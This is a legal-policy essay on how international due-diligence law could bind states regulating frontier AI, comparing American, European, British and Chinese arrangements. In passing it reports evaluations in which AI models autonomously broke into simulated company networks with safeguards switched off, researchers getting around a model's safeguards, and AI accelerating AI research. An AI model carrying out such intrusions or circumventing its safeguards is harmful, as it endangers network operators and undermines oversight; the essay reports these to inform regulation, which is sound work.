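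The duty to notify is the hardest element to transfer to frontier AI, because a model that can break into computer networks could affect every state, and a detailed warning could help attackers. A state could sensibly send a short warning to every party and give technical details only to states whose systems are exposed. Publishing evaluations would fulfil part of the duty with little effort.

### How new evidence raises the standard

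Diligence can become more demanding as knowledge grows. Evidence about AI and hacking accumulated over roughly a year, and most of it was public:

- In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat its projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.
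- In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI found, at a task that would take a person about 20 hours.
- In August OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level. A model at that level can, for example, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.
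- On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated network, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

The February revision shortened the estimated doubling time for task length from eight months to 4.7, which raises growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. A government still hiring and budgeting on the older figure in the summer of 2026 would have been preparing for much slower growth than the revised estimate implied.

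AISI spent five months building the network it used in December and did not deliberately leave a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and that GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 runs that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A test that one model always fails can therefore be easy for its successor.

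AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the result does not reflect public use, because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Nobody was defending the network either, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. But the test does show what the models are capable of, and that is enough to require more of a state that has pledged to prevent cyberattacks. The state should test comparable models for hacking ability, check that the safeguards hold and that thieves cannot steal the models, and warn the operators of important networks.

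Before April 2026, a government could fairly have said that no model had completed even AISI's easier network test. By December, no government with an AI policy could plausibly call this danger unforeseeable, because the results were public. But the pace surprised even AISI, whose chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of the hardest network, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." A judge should therefore not fault a government for failing to predict the month, but the government could see that models were improving and should have planned for it.

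The evidence on AI that speeds up AI research is less direct. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. In November 2026 it estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a slightly higher interval of about 1.3 to 3. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the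 next year.

If the central estimate is right, a government that reviews its policy once a year now faces as much change between reviews as it used to face in two years. It would also have reason to examine what companies do internally as well as what they release, because this acceleration comes largely from developers using models in their own research.

A government could not do that by reading the published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. Readers therefore got METR's conclusion without most of the support for it. A diligent host state would ask Anthropic for the missing material in confidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*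 (2026) covered the finding the day it came out, so the state could hardly claim to be unaware of it.

In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey the company cited was weak evidence. From then on, a government that relied on a developer's self-assessment knew of a specific reason to check it.

None of this would oblige a government to shut a developer down. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. When a model may have crossed a warning threshold, the diligent response is to find out more and prepare for the next model. A government that was less concerned by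 the same evidence could still be diligent, provided it had examined that evidence and recorded its reasons.

### Host states and user states

A state's power over frontier AI depends largely on where the developers are. A state that hosts a leading developer can inspect it, delay its releases and penalise it for hiding information. It would owe everything in the checklist, at a demanding level, because no other government is as well placed to do the work. A small budget would be a weak excuse, since the state could charge developers for their evaluations.

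Two states sometimes share the role of host, as when a company has its headquarters in one country and trains its models in a data centre in another. The headquarters state can give orders to the company's directors, while the other state can inspect the data centre and require its operator to report large training runs. Neither state may leave the duty entirely to the other, but each is responsible only for the steps it could have taken itself.

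A country of four million people with no AI developers, whose hospitals and banks use foreign models, cannot stop a company abroad from training a model or see the model before release. But it can find out which models its essential services depend on, make those services report incidents, protect its networks and prosecute people who misuse AI. It may rely on the host state's evaluation of a model unless it has reason to doubt that evaluation.

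The Court accepted in paragraph 283 that a state may not be at fault if it lacks the capacity to obtain scientific information or act on it properly. This would excuse the small country for not building its own test network, but not for ignoring AISI's December results, which its officials could read for free. A rich user state would owe more, perhaps including its own testing team or a share in one. The Court also expects states to pursue knowledge-sharing, so a host that kept all its findings to itself would make it harder for user states to meet their own duty and would weaken its claim to have acted diligently.

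The division between host states and user states is less clear for models that anyone can download. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, people elsewhere can run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards. The host state then loses most of its control over the model, so its assessment before release matters more than it would for a model that stays on the developer's servers. User states have more to supervise because there are now copies of the model within their jurisdiction.

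A user state should be careful not to copy a host state's policy. If it promised to evaluate every foreign model before release, it would have no means of keeping that promise. It might then breach the first sentence of the clause, because a government can hardly intend to carry out a policy it knows to be impossible.

### Twelve models, nine evaluations and one late report

State D is an invented host state with several leading developers. It promises in its policy that its authority will evaluate every model above a computing power threshold before release. It also promises to report each serious incident to the other parties within 15 days. Over two years, developers release twelve models above the threshold, and the authority evaluates nine of them in time. State D takes 40 days to report one incident.

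Suppose first that D owes a result, for example because the negotiators wrote "undertakes to carry out" in the clause. The judge then needs to check little more than dates. D was in breach three times, when developers released models that the authority had not evaluated. It was in breach a fourth time when day 15 passed without a report, and that breach lasted 25 days. A shortage of staff does not excuse any of these breaches, and the nine completed evaluations do not make up for the three missed ones. Evaluating those three models later does not help D either, because it promised to evaluate them before release.

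A duty of result can also be too easy to satisfy. If D's policy does not define what counts as an evaluation, D could have complied by spending an afternoon on each of the twelve models.

Under the model clause as drafted, D only has to take measures aimed at carrying out its policy, so the three missed evaluations are evidence of a breach but don't establish one. The judge has to find out why D missed them. Suppose D expected eight models and hired enough people to evaluate nine. The table gives four versions of what happened next.

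| Version | What D knew | What D did | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | In the last six months, developers announced four more models than it had expected | It sought more staff at once, evaluated the most capable models first and delayed the other three for as long as its law allowed | No breach |
| Refusal | Its authority forecast twelve models in month 6 | The authority asked for ten more evaluators, and the finance ministry refused without giving a reason | Breach |
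| Ignorance | It expected eight because it never asked developers about their plans, although they had announced them publicly | It sought no more staff | Breach |
| Deception | A developer understated the computing power behind three models | Its audits exposed this after release, and it fined the developer and evaluated the models | No breach, if its audits were adequate |

In the version where the finance ministry refuses, the authority did what it could, but international law treats the conduct of every state organ as the state's own, so the ministry's decision is D's decision. The ministry might have had a good reason, such as an epidemic, but it would have to give one. D could be in breach even before the first unevaluated release, because it knew of the shortfall from month 6 and had time to act.

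Asking for staff is not always enough either. Suppose the ministry approves ten posts, but the authority fills only two in a year because developers pay five times as much. If D just left the same job advertisement up for eighteen months, it would comply only on paper. It has to try something else, such as higher salaries, outside contractors or evaluators on loan from another state.

A staff shortage explains why an evaluation was late, but not why the developer could release the model before the evaluation was finished. If D's law lets the authority hold back a model until then, D could have kept its promise with the staff it had, though models would have been released later. D would need a good reason for not using that power. In the surprise version, the law allowed only a short delay, so a claimant would ask whether D should have given its authority a stronger power from the start.

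It also matters which three models D missed. Leaving them until last made sense if they were minor updates to models the authority had already evaluated. D would need a much better explanation if one was the year's most capable model and published tests had shown what its predecessor could do to a company network.

The judge would ask the same kind of questions about the late report. If the developer hid the incident for 38 days and D reported it two days after finding out, the delay was mostly the developer's, and the judge would ask whether D had required prompt reports and punished companies that failed to make them. If D knew on day 2 and its ministries spent the next 38 days arguing over the wording, D has a poor excuse, because it already had everything it needed to report. Even then, a single lapse might not show a lack of diligence. One late report out of forty suggests a mistake,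 whereas one out of two suggests that D has no working system.

D's promise does not make clear whether the 15 days run from the incident or from the day D learned of it. If they run from the day D learned of it, D was not late in the version where the developer hid the incident. If the treaty also required reports within a fixed time of learning of an incident, as a separate duty of result, the delay caused by the ministries' argument over wording would put D in breach, no matter how many other reports it had sent on time.

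As with climate pledges, nobody would have to show that any of the three models caused harm. The Court also held that any party to the climate treaties may object when another party breaches its main duties to cut emissions, because those treaties protect an interest all parties share. A party that has suffered no injury may demand that the breach stop, but it may not claim compensation for itself. An AI treaty could expressly give its parties the same right. Otherwise D might argue that only states harmed by its developers' models could complain.

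### If experts disagree about the risk

A government might argue that it cannot owe much diligence over a danger that experts dispute. Even Druzin and colleagues, who think states must regulate AI, accept that most experts who warn of extinction do not claim it is likely. They cite a 2022 survey in which a large minority of AI researchers, over a third, believed AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as nuclear war.

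The argument succeeds in part. The stringent standard for climate change rests on settled science, so a judge could not automatically apply it to every danger from AI. The Court also considers the probability and seriousness of a harm together, so a claimant would have to make the case for each danger separately. That case is already strong for hacking, where a government institute has measured what models can do, but much weaker for human extinction, for which no comparable test is possible.

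Disagreement does not excuse inaction, however, because a state that must take precautions may not disregard plausible signs of danger. When a risk is disputed, a state could reasonably be expected to take relatively cheap, reversible steps, such as testing models, questioning developers and planning for emergencies. Requiring a ban based on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

Under the model clause, D has also chosen its own aims. If its policy names loss of control over AI as a danger, D cannot stop working on that danger merely because some experts think it remote, as they probably did when D wrote the policy. D could revise the policy if the evidence changed, but it would have to give a better reason than that experts disagree. Its ministers' statements would count too. In 2023 Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that reducing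 the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". A government that had said this would struggle to argue later that nobody could take the risk seriously.

### If strict rules drive developers abroad

D might also argue that strict enforcement would only push its developers into countries with weaker rules, where the danger would remain but D could no longer inspect them. This is a serious argument about which means D should use, since a measure that puts a developer beyond anyone's supervision may be a poor way to prevent harm.

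But D would need evidence that its developers would leave. A developer that threatens to leave may be bargaining, and a short evaluation gives it little reason to move an entire company. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, Constantin reports, and OpenAI launched the model the same month. This was one hacking test rather than a full evaluation, and it used a network that had taken months to build, but it suggests that an authority with its tests ready need not delay a release for long. The developer might care more about having to show officials its secrets, in which case D could offer stronger confidentiality before considering weaker tests.

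D could also apply its rules to any model sold in its market, so that a company could not avoid evaluation by moving abroad and selling the same model to D's customers. This would work better for a large market than a small one. The rules would not cover a model that the developer used only in its own research, or one that people could download from abroad.

If the developer moved to another state in the treaty, that state would take on a host's duties under its own policy. D should tell the new host what it knows about the developer's models. Neither state could excuse its own inaction by blaming the other, since the Court rejected a similar plea of futility in the genocide case.

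The objection is strongest when the developer can move to a state outside the treaty, which would owe at most the scattered duties in existing law. D might then reasonably choose lighter supervision that kept the company within its jurisdiction, provided this could still achieve what D had promised. If no lighter supervision could do both, D could promise less when it next renewed its policy, because the model clause, unlike the Paris Agreement, does not require each pledge to go further than the last. Until then, D would have to keep pursuing the policy it had communicated.

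## How current American, European, British and Chinese arrangements would measure up

None of these four governments has pledged its AI policy under a treaty like the Paris Agreement, so none can be in breach of the duty of conduct such a treaty would create. The diligence checklist is applied here only as a trial, with each government's current arrangements taken as its policy and on the assumption that each has promised to prevent serious harm from frontier AI. Without that assumption, a government could pass simply because it had promised very little.

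The same four questions apply to the American, European, British and Chinese arrangements: does each have legal power over developers, gather its own information about risks, enforce its rules and revise them? As of December 2026, none of the arrangements does well on all four questions.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over developers? | Partial: export controls, but no general power over releases | Yes, for models on the EU market | No dedicated power | Yes, for services offered to the Chinese public |
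| Own risk information? | Yes, much of it classified | Yes, with power to demand it since August 2026 | Yes, and it publishes a lot | Yes, but mostly about content |
| Enforcement? | Yes, once in June 2026, under rules nobody has published | Too early to judge | Little to enforce | Yes, but mostly about content |
| Revision? | Fast but erratic | Built into the law, but slow | Tests change quickly, the law does not | Frequent |
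| Best point in its favour | It restricted a model within weeks of its release | Developers owe legal duties backed by large fines | It tests leading models before release | Officials can stop a service before launch |
| Best point against it | Outsiders cannot check the rules | It has barely used its powers | A developer can refuse to cooperate | Its binding rules largely miss catastrophic risks |

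The four also start from different positions. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, and several others are in China. Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by an American company. The EU mostly uses models developed elsewhere. Although it is not a state, it is a party to the Paris Agreement and could join an AI treaty in the same way.

### United States

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a compulsory licence.

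Ten days later the government restricted two models anyway, ordering Anthropic to stop foreign nationals anywhere from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the ban would have covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company suspended access for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

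Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies a 2018 export control law as the directive's likely legal basis. The law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used this power over sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. A power over exports is also poorly suited to dangers at home, since it would not stop an American citizen from misusing a model or an American developer from using one in its own research. A separate Just Security article argues that turning the government's voluntary framework into a permit system would need a basis in statute, which the order does not claim, and that courts would otherwise block it.

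The United States probably has more technical capacity to gather information about AI models than any other government. The order sets up a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count. The agency reportedly wants access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). But the order creates no similar process for biological weapons or loss of control, so a government that had pledged to prevent those harms would need to show that it tests for them elsewhere.

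The export controls seem to have made other companies more cooperative. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is therefore "voluntary" in name only. The paper criticises this, but someone assessing the government's diligence might count it in the government's favour, because companies take its requests seriously.

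The same think tank warns that an administration could use this power to reward friends and punish enemies. Restricting a model to punish an enemy would not count as an effort to prevent harm, which is what a duty of conduct would require. Anthropic maintained that the weaknesses in its models were minor and shared by other companies' models. If so, a diligent government would have examined those models too, but outsiders cannot tell whether this government did.

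American policy has also changed abruptly. President Trump revoked the previous administration's requirement in January 2025 and introduced a voluntary review 17 months later (PPC Land, 2026). The new order was a quick response to new evidence, coming less than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, but the 17 months without a replacement are harder to defend.

California's frontier AI law would also count in the United States' favour. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Under an order of December 2025, the federal government has been trying to discourage state AI laws that conflict with its lighter approach (Morrison Foerster, 2025). If it succeeded without replacing those laws, a judge would count that as weakening the country's measures.

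### European Union

The EU has the clearest legal powers of the four. Under the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires the developers of such models to:

- evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
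- protect the models against theft and attack

These duties apply to foreign companies that put their models on the EU market.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require developers to reduce risks (Wilson Sonsini 2026). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer that put a model on the market before August 2025 has until August 2027 to make it comply.

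The Commission had no power to demand access to Mythos when it appeared in April 2026, because enforcement was to begin a year after companies' duties did. It did not confirm an agreement with Anthropic until 1 June. An AI Office with the same ability to test models but earlier legal powers might not have had to wait. The gap does not necessarily show a lack of diligence, since companies need time to prepare for new rules, but the EU would have to explain why the regulator also needed a further year.

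Four months of enforcement is too short a record to judge. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers. An association of small technology companies complained that Europe had said nothing about the first recorded break-in by an autonomous AI. A regulator can reasonably start by talking, but if it finds a violation and the company won't fix it, more talking would begin to look like compliance only on paper.

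The EU also amended the Act in 2026, postponing rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring and education, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These rules mostly cover how people use AI, not the frontier models themselves, so the delay weakens the EU's case only slightly. If the EU had included these rules in its pledge, it would have to show that other measures filled the gap.

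The same amendments strengthened the AI Office, which alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). This avoids the risk that each of 27 national authorities assumes another is dealing with a problem.

The EU's AI Act provides for regular reviews and lets the Commission change the computing threshold without new legislation. Its more serious weakness is that it largely exempts research on models before developers put them on the market, so the AI Office has much less power over a model that a company uses only to speed up its own research. The EU could do little about such research by the foreign developers whose models it uses, but it would not have that excuse for a developer based in France.

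### United Kingdom

Britain's arrangements are almost the reverse of the EU's. AISI has excellent information but no statutory power to demand access to a model, inspect a developer or delay a release. It is part of a government ministry and works through agreements with companies. Those agreements have given it early access to leading models, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

The British government gave the predecessor of its AI Security Institute (AISI) £100 million in 2023, before most countries had a comparable body. AISI has since revised its tests and forecasts repeatedly, and it publishes results that other states can use. A judge could require little more of a country of Britain's size in gathering information about risks.

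If a test finds something alarming, AISI can tell the developer and the public, but the government has no dedicated law to stop the company from releasing the model anyway. Other regulators can act against particular abuses, such as mishandling personal data, but they cannot block a release on the grounds that the model is good at hacking.

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, and its government had a large parliamentary majority to pass them. Britain still has no dedicated AI law, and the government now wants international agreement first, through its proposed Manchester Compact. Negotiating with other states is part of diligence, and a country that acts alone may lose developers. But the model clause requires domestic measures, so negotiations could justify a short delay but not an indefinite one. Parliament could now create a limited power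 to demand information and access, and leave stricter rules until there is an agreement.

Britain would find it easier to justify doing little about American models than about Google DeepMind's. It has little leverage over a company in California beyond access to the British market, whereas Google DeepMind's directors and many of its researchers are in London.

### China

China was one of the first countries to adopt binding rules on generative AI. Its interim measures on generative AI services took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under Article 19, officials can inspect a provider and require it to explain its training data and algorithms, and under Article 21 they can order it to suspend a service.

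The authorities use these powers. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign, which is more interventions than most governments could show. Some of the products had not completed the required registration.

Most of this effort concerns what AI systems produce. A technical standard that officials have used in assessments since 2024 lists 31 risks, including content that undermines the state, discrimination, and violations of privacy or commercial rights. The standard mentions malware and biological weapons only as longer-term concerns, outside that list. A judge would give China considerable credit for this work if it had pledged to control harmful content. If the pledge were instead to prevent serious harm from frontier AI, the judge would have to ask how many of those 3,500 interventions concerned a dangerous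 capability.

The interim measures also exclude companies and research institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they have the same weakness on internal use as the EU's rules. It is also unclear how well rules about "services" fit developers that publish a model's weights for anyone to download, as several leading Chinese companies do.

A Chinese national framework on AI safety, revised in September 2025, does discuss more extreme dangers, such as the loss of human control and AI's help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It is guidance, not law, but it would still be evidence that officials knew of these dangers.

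China revises its rules often. Since 2022 it has issued separate measures on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and labels for AI-generated content. According to the Chinese outlet ifeng, its economic planning agency announced in November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Standards that broad could close the gap on development and internal use, but they won't count as a measure until the government adopts them.

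### Can voluntary cooperation count as diligence?

The law of the sea offers a close precedent. Nauru, a Pacific island state, wanted to sponsor a seabed mining company but feared liability for damage that could cost more than the country had. In a 2010 paper circulated by the International Seabed Authority, Nauru raised the idea that a sponsoring state might fulfil its duties through a contract in which the company promised to follow the mining rules and gave the state power to inspect its work and carry out environmental audits.

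The Seabed Disputes Chamber of ITLOS, in paragraphs 223 to 226 of its 2011 opinion, rejected the idea that a sponsoring state could meet its obligations through a contract alone. A contract could not replace laws and administrative measures, and it created no obligations that anyone outside it could rely on. The Chamber also objected to the lack of transparency, since a contract might never become public and other states could not verify that the sponsor had met its obligations.

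This precedent weighs against voluntary AI schemes, because most are less binding on companies than Nauru's contract would have been. But it doesn't settle the question, because the law of the sea expressly requires a sponsoring state to adopt laws and regulations, whereas the model clause requires "domestic measures, including monitoring and enforcement" and leaves their form to the state. A government could satisfy the clause partly through voluntary agreements if those agreements worked.

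A judge could test these arrangements by asking what would happen if a developer refused to comply. In China it could lose permission to offer its service, and in the EU it could be fined. In Britain it might suffer some harm to its reputation. In the United States, the consequences would depend on whether officials were willing to use export controls again. Bove, citing Politico, writes that Anthropic's chief executive resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, so refusal is a real possibility.

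Supporters of voluntary schemes can fairly reply that testing can start sooner without legislation. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the AI Office could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. AISI was testing models within months of its creation. A state that insisted on legislating before testing would have known much less about the risks for several years. Voluntary access is therefore a good way to begin, particularly when a government does not yet know what to regulate.

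Having no legal power to fall back on becomes harder to defend as the evidence grows. After AISI's results of December 2026, a state that hosts a leading developer and has pledged to prevent cyberattacks would need such a power.

### Does secrecy defeat assessment?

The American framework is the hardest of the four to assess because the government will not publish it. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) reports that the administration finished it on 1 August 2026. The group sued a month later under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain it. Officials soon released 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. In early November officials declined to produce the key documents despite a September agreement with the group (The Information,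 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

A state can keep some information secret and still be diligent, since detailed test results could help attackers. The case for hiding the rules themselves is much weaker, because attackers gain little from knowing which models the government reviews, how long a review lasts or who can order a delay. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still doesn't know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would make it harder for allied states to do their own testing.

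International courts have been cautious about treating secrecy as proof of wrongdoing. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, and the International Court of Justice did not hold the refusal against it. In the Bosnian genocide case, Serbia supplied some defence council records with passages blacked out. The Court did not order Serbia to produce full copies, though it took note of Bosnia's suggestion that it could draw its own conclusions. So an American refusal to disclose the framework would not establish a breach.

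But the *Corfu Channel* judgment also helps a claimant, because the Court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when Albania had exclusive control over its waters. A claimant against a secretive host state could argue for the same treatment, since that state controls nearly all the evidence about its testing. The claimant might point to dangerous models released without any visible restriction, or to key staff leaving the testing body. The state could answer by showing its records to a judge or reviewer in confidence. If it refused to do even this, it would have trouble proving it had made a serious effort.

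Secrecy also affects the diligence of other states. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told a Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced models to stop publishing its findings (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). User states that had relied on those reports would then know less, even if the American government still knew as much as before.

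China publishes lists of registered services but not the full assessments behind them, and much of what developers tell the EU's AI Office stays confidential. But the basic rules are public in both cases, so a reviewer can at least compare what officials did with what the law required. That comparison is impossible for the United States without the framework, however good US testing may be.

### Can strength on one question make up for weakness on another?

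A judge could not simply add up the four answers, because Britain's testing and the EU's legal powers are both impressive and neither has an obvious substitute. A government that knows a model is dangerous may be unable to prevent its release without the power to restrain the developer, and one that has strong powers but poor information may not realise that it should use them.

The Court's approach to diligence leaves room for some trade-offs. For example, a state with very good tests might meet the standard with narrower powers if it could use those powers quickly, but it would still need a minimum of both. Extensive enforcement against one kind of harm also does not show effort against another. Neither China's record of enforcement on content nor American testing for hacking would excuse a failure to test whether models can help with biological weapons.

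A fair judge would also take each government's circumstances into account. Britain and the EU could combine their strengths, with AISI's evaluators testing models that the AI Office had the power to demand. This could satisfy much of the checklist for both, provided each could use the results in its own jurisdiction. Britain would still need its own power over Google DeepMind, because an EU order would cover the company's business in the EU but not a model it used only in London.
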